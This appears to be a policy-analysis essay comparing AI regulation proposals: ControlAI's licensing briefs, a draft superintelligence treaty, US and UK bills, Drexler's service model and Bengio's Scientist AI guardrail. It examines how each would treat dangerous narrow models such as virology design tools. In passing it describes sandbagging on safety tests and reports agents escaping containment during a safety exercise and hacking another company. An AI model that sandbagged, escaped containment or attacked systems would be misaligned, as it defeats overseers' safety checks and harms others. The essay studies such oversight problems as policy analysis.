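The fourth prohibition, on "unbounded" systems, is the most likely to affect a dangerous narrow model. A system is unbounded if its developer can't say in advance what it will and won't be able to do.

Miotti wants AI developers to justify a prediction of what a system can do before they deploy it. He takes the idea from engineering, in keeping with ControlAI's stated aim of applying the standards of high-risk industries to AI. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it, but he says AI developers find out what a system can do only after training it, and sometimes discover new abilities a year later.

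This is fairly easy for some systems. Miotti describes a network that scans for cancer. Its developer can be confident that it will not hack other computers, because it has learned only from medical images, outputs only text, and is not connected to anything that runs code. He also says one can be confident that AlphaFold, which he calls a marvel of science and engineering, will output only protein structures.

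Miotti rejected the podcast host's suggestion that "unbounded" simply means "general". He thinks developers could in principle put bounds on a general system too, although nobody has yet done so. They would need to predict only its capabilities of concern. By this he means any capability that people consider dangerous or that is illegal in a particular jurisdiction, such as helping to develop biological weapons or assisting with classified information about nuclear weapons. He doesn't mind how developers prove that these capabilities are bounded. They could read the model's internal workings, if the science becomes good enough, or show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked it out from other material.

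In the UK brief, ControlAI turns this idea into a rule against developing or deploying AI "for which a robust safety case cannot be made regarding capabilities of concern". The US brief contains a drafting slip. It forbids AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which, read literally, would allow only systems that nobody can show to be safe. ControlAI evidently meant the UK wording.

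The briefs also extend the rule to development, whereas Miotti spoke of predictions before deployment. This is an improvement for hazardous models, given Aguirre's point about leaks and theft. But the rule becomes harder to comply with, because the developer has to make a case about a model that does not exist yet. This is easier for narrow systems, because developers can roughly predict from the training data what the system will be able to do.

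### The three licences

Under the US brief, an American company would deal with three licences if it wanted to train a large general model and sell it to biologists as a research assistant.

The company first needs chips. Under ControlAI's proposal, any cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. The licence holder would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are, much as a bank does. The threshold is low enough that about ten of Nvidia's newest chips would reach it, by Aguirre's estimate of chip speeds.

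If the training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the company also needs a training licence. It must submit detailed plans for reducing the risks of the model's intended use, including a procedure for shutting the model down if the risk becomes unacceptable. Aguirre would ask only for a report at this level of compute. A data centre at the compute licence's threshold would have to run at full speed for more than three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the compute licence applies at a much smaller scale than the training licence.

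The company needs an application licence to turn the trained model into a product. It has to declare the product's purpose and the sector in which customers will use it. Approval is automatic if the product is substantially similar to one that already has a licence and has no significant new capabilities. The licence also lets the regulator check modified versions of the model. It doesn't replace the approvals that a sector already requires, so a medical product would still have to satisfy the medical regulator. ControlAI explains in a footnote that without the application licence, a company could build a dangerous general-purpose model and escape scrutiny by seeking approval for only one narrow use of it.

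The UK brief has the same three licences and thresholds, but ControlAI does not ask British applicants to declare a purpose or sector, and does not mention sector approvals. Applicants for a training licence must instead match the commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

The American system works reasonably well for the biologists' assistant. Officials would know that the company was selling a powerful model to biologists, and they could ask what virology the model covered. They would still have to decide whether extra training on viral genomes was a "significant" upgrade or qualified for automatic approval. The sector approvals might add little, because an agency that approves medicines examines the medicine, and a firm that only sells design software to other laboratories may have nothing to submit.

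A rival company that trained a virology model from scratch, using as much computation as AlphaFold, would need neither a training licence nor an application licence. It would use one fifty-thousandth of the computation that triggers a training licence, and application licences apply to products built on a licensed model. If the company rented its chips from a provider with a compute licence, the provider would know the company's name. But ControlAI wants these identity checks to keep large-scale computing power away from unregulated AI development, and it doesn't tell providers to ask about viruses. The company could also train the model on a machine in its own office. On Aguirre's figures, one of Nvidia's newest chips could in theory do the whole calculation in under six hours, though real training is slower.

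### Prohibitions below the thresholds

ControlAI relies on the four prohibitions, not the licences, to deal with small models. The regulator could enforce the prohibitions against any model, so that, in the words of the US brief, "even models operating below regulatory thresholds do not engage in hazardous activities". ControlAI equates the prohibitions with the unacceptable risks that governments promised at the Seoul summit to define.

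Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that thresholds on training compute are not enough. Developers had already improved models greatly without extra compute by better balancing model size against the amount of training data, and o1 did much of its computation while answering questions, which a limit on training compute does not count. He therefore wants several kinds of regulation at once.

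It is less clear how the regulator would learn that a small developer had broken a prohibition. Officials see the plans of a developer above the threshold when it applies for its mandatory licence. ControlAI has no comparable procedure for a developer below the threshold, who seems to need a safety case but not to have to show it to anybody. Officials might demand the document after a tip-off or an accident. Aguirre's injunctions have much the same weakness, though ControlAI's officials would at least have a rule to enforce once they had found the developer.

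The simplest fix would be to require a safety case from the developer of every AI system. Judging by Miotti's cancer scanner, the case for a simple narrow system such as a spam filter could fit on a page. The regulator would, however, have to read a very large number of these cases, almost all for harmless software. Requiring them only for systems trained on certain kinds of data would be more practical, but ControlAI has not proposed this in the briefs.

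### What ControlAI says about biology, cyber and weapons

In his interview, Miotti, the head of ControlAI, calls biological weapons a classic example of a capability of concern. He also uses them to answer the charge that international controls on AI would be authoritarian, pointing out that private citizens already cannot build biological weapons and that people are glad of it. The US and UK briefs refer to capabilities of concern but never mention biology, so an official who had read only the brief would not know that biological weapons are among them.

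The US brief covers cyber threats in its ban on breakout. ControlAI forbids AI systems to access external networks, even with authorisation, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of the access unsafe by design, and adds in brackets that "this ensures that AI models do not pose cybersecurity threats". This is true only of threats in which the AI itself accesses another system. An AI can also pose a threat without breaking out, by finding a flaw and reporting it to a human attacker. The UK brief contains the same ban without the bracketed claim.

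Neither brief restricts weapons. ControlAI remarks on the subject only once, when the American version lists protecting "our warfighters" among the benefits of specialised AI.

Miotti does discuss misuse in Phase 1, where he argues against letting powerful models spread. With eight billion people on the planet, he says, some of those who obtain a dangerous system will be terrorists, sociopaths or rogue states. He would rather restrict access early, because he thinks that if dangerous technology reaches every house, only intrusive surveillance can keep people safe. The argument applies equally well to a virus-design model that anyone can download. But Miotti applies it to "sufficiently powerful" AI systems and doesn't say whether a system could qualify because of its subject alone.

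### Critics of the definitions

In June 2025 Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, held one devoted to finding weaknesses in ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* has the abstract of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who reviewed each of the plan's six policies. He reports correcting vague definitions and finding the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. He also thought the licensing framework was inequitable and the incentives for countries to join the treaty were too weak. He goes further than the plan by proposing to halt the development of general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up, and to begin oversight when the chips are manufactured.

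This is the summary of a competition entry, so it is modest evidence that the definitions are unsound, though a reviewer found the analysis thoughtful and singled out its point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during a test. Sandbagging would undermine a safety case that relied on test results. The danger is much greater for general models than for narrow ones, since a protein model does not detect when it is being tested. With a narrow model, the developer is more likely to distort the results, by choosing easy tests.

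Another participant described how a laboratory might train several models that each stay below the compute threshold and then merge them into a stronger one. Aguirre's method of counting, which the briefs don't include, would deal with this because it adds up the computation behind all the merged models.

As soon as the plan appeared, one reader objected that its ban on AI improving AI would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. The authors replied that they had defined found systems precisely in order to limit the burden, and that the ban would affect only a very small part of AI activity. A second reader then asked whether the definition in fact covered ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system of the day, which would make the ban still seem onerous.

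The second reader was right about the category, and A Narrow Path made a fair point about the ban. Nearly all modern AI systems are found systems, but the plan prohibits a found system only from improving another one, and most people who use ChatGPT are not using it to build its successor. The ban would be expensive for AI companies, however, because Miotti himself said in the Future of Life Institute interview that Anthropic and OpenAI already used their current models to speed up engineers working on the next ones. The first reader preferred the other conditions, including the one on unbounded systems, and said that a plan that emphasised them more would be more attractive.

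### Could the "unbounded" rule stop a virology model?

Imagine a narrow model that designs changes to viruses. A user enters a virus's genome, and the model returns an altered version that is likely to make the virus spread more easily. The model can't do anything else, and its developer knows this.

If the purpose of the rule is predictability, the model passes, because its developer can say in advance exactly what kind of output it will produce, as Miotti says of AlphaFold. The rule's name and ControlAI's stated aim in the UK brief, that AI systems should "remain predictable and controllable", both support this reading. But under this reading, a program that predictably helps to make a weapon would also pass.

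If the developer instead has to show that the model will not supply a capability of concern, the model fails, because making viruses more transmissible is the only thing it does. The operative wording of the UK rule supports this reading, since it requires a safety case "regarding capabilities of concern" and not merely a description of the system. Miotti has also said that the developer of a general system should demonstrate that it will not produce information on biological weapons, and it would be odd to require this of a chatbot but not of a program that produces nothing else.

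The stricter reading seems better, both as an interpretation and as policy. It would make ControlAI's plan tougher on this model than Aguirre's tiers are. The rule has no exemption for narrow, passive or small systems.

The rule would be harder to apply to a model with more ordinary uses. Suppose a model only predicts which mutations let a virus evade antibodies. A vaccine company needs to know this, and so would someone who wanted to defeat the vaccine. The developer cannot remove the dangerous knowledge, as Miotti suggests the developer of a general model might do with chemistry, because the useful knowledge is the same. The best available safety case would probably depend on who may use the model, what records the company keeps and how it protects the files. ControlAI does not say whether such precautions count. The rule would prohibit a good deal of legitimate research if they don't,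 and even if they do, a developer who publishes the model's weights could hardly rely on them.

Of the bodies in the briefs, the AI Security Board is the most likely to settle these questions. ControlAI asks it to define thresholds and capabilities "for licensing requirements". This task may also cover the capabilities of concern in the prohibitions, since no other body in the brief has a similar one, but ControlAI does not say so. Experts would staff the American board, with input from industry, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, and help from a scientific advisory group from leading universities. The board could also order the shutdown of dangerous models and applications, and ControlAI does not limit this power to models above the thresholds.

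The board could therefore block a dangerous virology model even if the rule on unbounded systems did not cover it. But it would need biologists among its members or advisers, and ControlAI asks only for expertise in AI capabilities, risks and safety measures. A board of AI specialists whose main task was to prevent superintelligence might take a long time to address viruses. It would also have to specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, since textbooks and search engines already give some. Until it did, the developer of the antibody model could not know whether the model was legal.

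## Treaties and bills that ban superintelligence but allow narrow AI

ControlAI's rule on unbounded systems might stop a dangerous virology model, depending on how officials read it. A treaty or a criminal law needs more exact wording, because inspectors and judges must apply it to people who dispute it. One draft treaty and two bills attempt such wording for superintelligence. ControlAI drafted one of the bills, for the British parliament, and left out its rule on unbounded systems.

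### The treaty's limits on training

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, and either country could veto its decisions. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the treaty includes a presumption that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

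The main limits apply to training compute:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, as further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | The developer hands over all code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight or approval |

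Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Governments would have to put any larger cluster in a monitored facility, but a laboratory could keep sixteen chips on its own premises and use them to train a model of AlphaFold's size in about four hours.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training based on what the finished model can do. They base the limits on compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

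Compute limits weaken as algorithms improve, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate the drafters cite. The treaty therefore also restricts four kinds of research: better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and better chip designs. The Technical Body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and try to keep the restrictions narrow.

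### The carve-outs for narrow AI

Article VIII contains the exception for research. Work on specific applications is unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward ASI levels", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. The article gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples. It also calls application-specific work "permitted and encouraged" on much the same condition, and adds drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

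Article IV separately lets the Technical Body make exceptions to the training rules for "safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exception could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues do not exclude biological, cyber or military work from either carve-out. The condition on research concerns only general ability, so a team could meet it while training a model to predict how poisonous a molecule is. The condition on training is more promising, because a Director-General could reasonably decide that a very large model of dangerous viruses is not safe. But the treaty doesn't define "safe", and developers need this exception only for large models, so small ones would not face this safety judgment.

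### Biology, hacking and armies under the treaty

Some of the treaty's other powers could still help. The Technical Body could pause a monitored training run that showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the inspectors could refuse to approve one, apparently for any reason. The Technical Body could also test declared models. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest checking that AIs are not becoming dangerously capable in specific domains. But the tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need to change, and the treaty has no procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model after training.

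The Director-General could lower a threshold immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would create a security risk. An obvious use of this power seems to be setting a much lower threshold for models trained on data about dangerous viruses. That threshold would be hard to enforce, because a laboratory could train such a model on sixteen chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored.

Another gap is that the treaty would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including open-weight ones, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop them. Somebody could download a large general model and train it further on virology without asking anyone, so long as the extra training stayed below 10^22 FLOP. Aguirre would also count the compute used to train the original model, which would at least bring the result to a regulator's attention.

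The treaty would hold militaries to the same training limits as everyone else, with some concessions on inspection. For example, a sensitive facility might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. The treaty has no rule about AI in weapons.

The treaty gives governments a reason to stay good at hacking. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a rogue project, Article XII would allow countries to sabotage it with cyber operations or destroy its hardware by military action. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. A country that expected to carry out a similar operation would want the best hacking tools it could get, which might well include narrow AI.

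### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Its full text was not yet public, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. The following week, Out-Law still expected him to introduce it in the Senate "in the coming weeks". The best guide to its contents is the one-page summary from Sanders and Casar.

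They give two definitions of superintelligence, and a system needs to meet only one:

- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or somebody could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" makes the first definition broader than Sanders's own description of superintelligence, in a post quoted by Axios, as "an artificial mind smarter than any human, capable of operating independently beyond our control". A system could meet the definition in the summary without being smarter than any human or operating independently. On the day Sanders made his announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might ban a product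 that was already on sale.

The first definition excludes narrow systems because they lack breadth, however good they are at their one task. The clause about easy modification would stop a company from avoiding the ban by selling a very capable general model as a coding assistant. Neither definition would cover a biological design model trained from scratch. A lawyer might argue that a model with many skills in virology covers "a broad range" of tasks, but this seems a strained reading of a bill about superintelligence.

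The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary doesn't define "advanced", so it is unclear whether work on narrow models would have to stop. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle, and would supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means forced dissolution.

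The power to remove capabilities is the part most relevant to hazardous systems. The summary gives subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of such capabilities. Both fit the incident Sanders cited in his announcement, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The summary may therefore list cyberattacks mainly because an out-of-control AI had just carried one out.

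The examples do not include biology, but the list may not be complete. A shorter version from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders mentions removing dangerous capabilities but gives no examples. An agency with that power could probably treat help with biological weapons as a dangerous capability. But it would monitor frontier systems, a term that usually refers to the most capable general models. Removal also makes little sense for a program with only one capability, since the agency would in effect be ordering the program destroyed.

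### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped ControlAI write it. MPs often propose bills without government backing to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel wants AI safety on the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

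ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence or generality.

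A narrow system could therefore count as superintelligence. Read literally, the definition covers a hacking program that can only shut down police and army communications across the country, and anyone who deliberately operated it could go to prison for life. A virology model probably falls outside the definition because, although it might contribute to a terrible epidemic, it would not do so by defeating the police.

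The draft also restricts "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is nearing superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four of them: attacking computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology. High-risk technology includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as robots and unmanned vehicles that can cause physical harm. Here ControlAI goes further than in its policy briefs, which never mention biology.

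But an AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". This means that people contribute nothing of substance, only supply "resources, access, or execution at the direction of the system", or otherwise do not meaningfully control the important steps.

A program that breaks into computers without supervision meets this test, whatever its size, but one that finds a flaw and leaves its user to exploit it probably doesn't.

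The test gives odd results in biology. Suppose a chatbot guides a novice through making a virus, one step at a time. The novice is only carrying out the system's directions, so the chatbot may well have the skill "independently", even though it never acts in the world. Now suppose a professional virologist uses a specialist design model, decides which changes to try and judges the results. A person controls the important steps, so the model probably does not qualify. Yet the virologist is more likely to succeed. (If the virologist merely entered a genome and accepted whatever came back, a court might decide the other way.)

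The specialist model could also fall outside the ban because a precursor skill must be one whose improvement people could reasonably regard as a sign of approaching superintelligence. That is plausible for a general chatbot getting better at planning laboratory work, but much less so for a model getting better at predicting how viruses mutate.

The draft covers AI that can design, produce, modify or procure a weapon. A drone that chooses its own targets does none of these things, so it appears to be outside this category, although an AI that designed the drone might be inside it. The main prohibitions bind the Crown, so a government laboratory could not claim a general exemption.

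For systems within these categories, anyone who deliberately tries to improve a precursor skill is treated as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and courts would order the destruction of the models. Beneficial intent is no defence. If a security firm trained an unsupervised program to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, in order to repair them, its directors might be committing a serious crime, because the program could break into other networks just as well. These rules go much further than Aguirre's proposal, which would require a safety case and audits for the same program.

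ControlAI's draft would also make it an offence to have AI carry out AI research, including the design of AI chips, without human approval at each important stage. The owner of a narrow chip-design program could therefore go to prison for using it without that approval, although Miotti said in his interview that he would allow AI to help Nvidia design chips. This is the draft's strictest limit on what a narrow system may work on.

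Two milder powers might be more useful against biological models. Ministers would prescribe precautions for AI developers, such as filtering out training data that would improve a precursor skill. These rules have no compute threshold, but the burden must be proportionate to the risk. When a precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level, ministers could also issue an emergency direction to stop work on a system for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule, and could renew it. However, both powers depend on the definition of a precursor skill, and therefore on the word "independently" in that definition. The simplest amendment would be to drop that word for biological and chemical weapons.

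### The price of a clear definition

Drafters have good reason to define a ban by something officials can measure. Scher and colleagues point out that numerical limits are common in treaties because they prevent arguments about what words mean. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, so they did not have to agree on which weapons were too destructive.

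The treaty's compute limits have this advantage. The American and British definitions rely more on judgement, since a court would have to decide how broad a "broad range" is or whether a program could really defeat the police, but they are more closely connected to the danger. Breadth and the ability to defeat the authorities are both signs that people might lose control of an AI, but they are poor guides to what a criminal could do with a narrow one.

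The drawback of a clear line is plainest in the treaty, which counts only compute. Suppose a carmaker wants to train a driving model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, while a small laboratory trains a model of AlphaFold's size to make viruses more transmissible. The carmaker, which would use 15,000 times as much compute, would break the treaty unless it obtained an exception. The laboratory would not even have to fill in a form, although its model is far more dangerous.

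Exceptions can correct the first mistake but not the second, because the carmaker has reason to apply for one, while a developer whose system is already allowed does not.

A limit can also change what people build. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels, restricted battleships. The naval powers then competed to build cruisers just under the size limit, and needed another treaty in 1930 to restrain that competition. A ban on general AI might similarly push money and talented people into narrow AI. Most of the results would be welcome, such as better drugs, but some of the money would probably go into hazardous models.

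States have sometimes banned a narrow technology by its purpose instead of its size. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness in combat. Scher and colleagues think this wording is too weak for superintelligence, because it would not stop somebody from testing such a system or making one by accident. Their objection is a good one for superintelligence, where one accident might be catastrophic, but it is weaker for a model whose makers set out to design a weapon. A law against making such models could be short and clear. It would not cover a vaccine laboratory's model with the same abilities, so the laboratory would need a licence or some other control on access.

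### Leaving misuse to other laws

A supporter of these bans can reply that other laws and institutions should deal with misuse. Sobel seemed to lean this way when he told parliament, according to Out-Law, that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. The British government seems to have the opposite priorities, since Figueiredo reports that it is exploring narrower security measures.

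Scher and colleagues argue instead that a halt would itself reduce misuse and give governments time to address the problem, although their main concern is misaligned AI. They suggest strong controls on misuse as one condition for ending the halt. They do not assign the handling of misuse to another institution, but they come closest when they recommend that the United States work with China now on standards for open-weight models and for tests related to biological weapons.

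Scher and colleagues' argument holds for general models, since criminals can't misuse a more capable chatbot if nobody may train one. But a halt does little about small specialist models, which laboratories could keep improving while it lasts. Scher and colleagues also name biological weapons as a possible case where attack is cheap and defence infeasibly difficult. If so, it is a poor plan to wait several decades, until the halt ends, to deal with models that might help design such weapons.

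The reply about other laws is stronger. A treaty on superintelligence needs both the United States and China, and either might refuse to sign if it also had to give up hacking tools or autonomous weapons. Health and security agencies know more about viruses than a body of AI inspectors would. Hacking is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI.

But most of these laws punish what a person does with a weapon or a computer, so they may not apply to the developer of a model. The international institutions also vary in strength. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections, which Scher and colleagues copied for their own treaty, but states have strengthened the Biological Weapons Convention mainly through non-binding measures agreed at conferences held every five years. Relying on it to oversee biological models would give new work to an institution that already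 struggles to check on laboratories.

Inspectors under the new rules could at least help the older institutions by sharing what they find, but both texts restrict this. Under the treaty, inspectors who visit a suspected site may pass on only information relevant to the treaty. ControlAI's British draft allows information obtained through its monitoring and enforcement powers to be used only for work under the act and for prosecuting offences under it. Suppose an inspector searching for superintelligence in a British laboratory found a small model for designing dangerous viruses that did not count as a precursor. Read literally, the draft would forbid the inspector to tell a biosecurity agency about it.

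## AI services and Scientist AI: safety through design

The treaty and the two bills would leave most dangerous narrow models to other laws. Other proposals build the restriction into the system itself. K. Eric Drexler describes a world of many limited services instead of one general agent, and Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a system that explains the world without acting in it. Both designs respond mainly to the fear that an AI will pursue its own goals, and they are harder to assess when the user is the one with the dangerous goal.

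### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler (2019) observes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that researchers have usually imagined superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He considers real AI systems quite unlike minds, and proposes to look instead at how developers produce these systems, what services they perform and what they will make possible.

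According to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program, for example, receives a document, computes for a few seconds, returns a translation and stops. An agent with an open-ended goal, by contrast, pursues it for as long as the agent runs.

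These bounds limit what a service does to complete a task, but they don't exclude harmful tasks. A program that designs a toxin within a week and a fixed budget is as much a service as one that designs a detergent. Drexler also expects automation to become "potentially thorough", so it could extend to the work that weapons chemists do today. The definition doesn't settle which services should be prohibited, so somebody would have to decide that separately.

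Dividing work among services might make misuse somewhat harder. A poisoner who needs a literature search, a molecule design and a chemical supplier has to go through three providers, any of whom may refuse. But each provider sees only part of the plan, and that part may look harmless.

Drexler returned to his report four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thinks its abstract model fits today's reality quite well, although language models have diverged far from anything he anticipated. If developers built every service separately, a translation program could not answer questions about chemistry. Today a single language model can do both, so putting bounds on each job does not limit the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects.

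### A Tool AI scenario

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, describes two possible futures up to 2035 in its AI Pathways project. In one, society relies on powerful but controllable Tool AI. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* lists Aguirre among the people who gave input, so the scenario is not fully independent of his *Keep the Future Human*.

The institute offers both scenarios as starting points for critique, "not predictions or endorsements". Both include timelines and enabling conditions, and the forecasting site Metaculus has published questions about their milestones. Such a scenario might inspire a law, but it has no legal force itself, so no official could cite it to stop or license a virology model.

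### How Scientist AI works

Scientist AI is a much more detailed design, though still a research plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a world model, which produces theories, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions.

The world model takes in observations and generates theories about what caused them. Suppose several patients on a hospital ward fall ill. One theory might be that the water made them ill, and another that a virus did. The world model keeps both theories and gives each a weight based on how well it fits the observations and how simple it is. Each extra bit of information needed to state a theory halves its weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than an equally accurate one gets about a thousandth of the weight.

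The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. In principle, it calculates this probability under every theory and averages the results using the theories' weights. No computer could go through all the theories, so a neural network approximates the average. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page of code but which takes a large network to play well. They expect more computing power to bring the network closer to the correct probability. So far, researchers have used these methods only on short theories in particular fields, and nobody has shown that they work at the scale of today's largest models.

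A language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody wrote a claim and infer why. The claim may be true, or the writer may be lying or misinformed. Its answer to a question about the flu should therefore reflect the evidence about the flu, not how many people have repeated a rumour.

### Why its designers call it non-agentic

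Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning ways to affect the world. A chess program, for example, has the goal of winning. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only by reporting probabilities. It would be trained to explain a fixed set of data and never rewarded for making something happen. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not follow a plan across conversations.

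Under Aguirre's test, Scientist AI is Tool AI because it has very little autonomy, though it may be extremely general and intelligent. But the first definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill does not mention autonomy, so a Scientist AI that matched people across a broad range of tasks could be illegal even if it only answered questions.

Scientist AI's designers have three uses in mind. It could help scientists by explaining data and proposing informative experiments, and it could serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AIs. It could also help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which Bengio and colleagues think humanity may need as a defence against a rogue one. The bans on superintelligence would presumably prohibit building that agent, at least while they lasted.

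### The guardrail rule

For each proposed action, Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm in the given context, and the guardrail applies a simple rule:

**Block the action if P(harm | action, context) > threshold.**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent running a laboratory proposes to grow a modified microbe. According to one theory, with a weight of 0.9, the modification weakens the microbe and the probability of harm is 0.001. According to another, with a weight of 0.1, it makes the microbe more infectious and the probability is 0.4. The average is:

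0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0009 + 0.04 = 0.0409

A threshold of 0.01 would block the experiment. Almost all the estimated risk comes from the less likely theory. A network that relied only on the more likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.001 and let the agent proceed. Bengio and colleagues consider such overconfidence a common result of ordinary training.

Averaging can still miss a danger that only a low-weight theory predicts. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the average risk would be about 0.005 and the guardrail would allow the experiment. Bengio and colleagues also describe a more cautious rule, which blocks an action if it is too likely to violate any plausible interpretation of the safety instructions. For example, an instruction to avoid dangerous pathogens may or may not cover a weakened vaccine strain. Applied to theories about the world, the cautious rule would use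 the plausible theory that predicts the highest risk. If a theory with a weight of 0.01 counts as plausible, the rule would put the risk at 0.4 and block the experiment.

This seems right for an irreversible harm such as an epidemic, but it would also stop much useful work, because in an uncertain field like virology some plausible theory will often predict that an experiment goes wrong. Someone would also have to choose a second number, the weight below which a theory is ignored.

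The right threshold depends on the size of the harm. Most laboratories would accept a 1 per cent chance of ruining an experiment, but nobody should accept a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic. Small risks also add up. A thousand actions that each have a 0.005 probability of causing harm would all pass a threshold of 0.01, but together they would cause an average of five harms. Bengio and colleagues cite aviation, where the accepted probability of catastrophic failure is below one in a billion flight hours, and concede that AI developers are far from measuring risk so precisely.

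### True answers that do harm

A system that takes no action can still give dangerous answers. Bengio and colleagues say that a user could exploit Scientist AI to design biological weapons or improve explosives. The system's honesty would make this worse, because accurate answers would help an attacker more than a chatbot's fabrications.

The designers therefore want the guardrail to screen answers as well as actions. A second copy of Scientist AI would assess whether a question or its answer posed an unacceptable risk, and the system would withhold the answer if so.

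LawZero, a non-profit with Bengio as its scientific director, is developing the Scientist AI design. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a user who asks how likely it is that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The system's central component, the Predictor, puts the probability at 55 per cent. Before the user sees this figure, the system estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing the figure will lead to an outcome the designers have marked as harmful. That risk is much too high, so the user receives only the word "noprediction".

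The latest version of the rule also depends on what would happen if the system refused. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare the log-odds of harm with and without the answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a chosen amount. The table below compares this rule with the simpler one using invented probabilities, with a threshold of 0.01 for the simpler rule and 1 for the log-odds rule.

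| Probability of harm if the system refuses | Probability of harm if it answers | Increase in log-odds | Simple rule | Log-odds rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 1.35 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 29% | 30% | 0.05 | Withhold | Answer |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a thousand | 6.91 | Answer | Withhold |

The last row shows an advantage of the new rule. An answer that makes an epidemic a thousand times more likely should probably stay secret even if the epidemic remains unlikely. (The formula replaces extremely small probabilities with a fixed minimum, so the designers would have to set that minimum well below the risks they care about.)

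The second row is more troubling. The user is very dangerous but can probably succeed without the system's help, perhaps because the answer is in a textbook, so refusing would achieve little. But if ten companies run such systems, each guardrail could allow the answer because the user would get it from one of the other nine, and then all ten would provide it.

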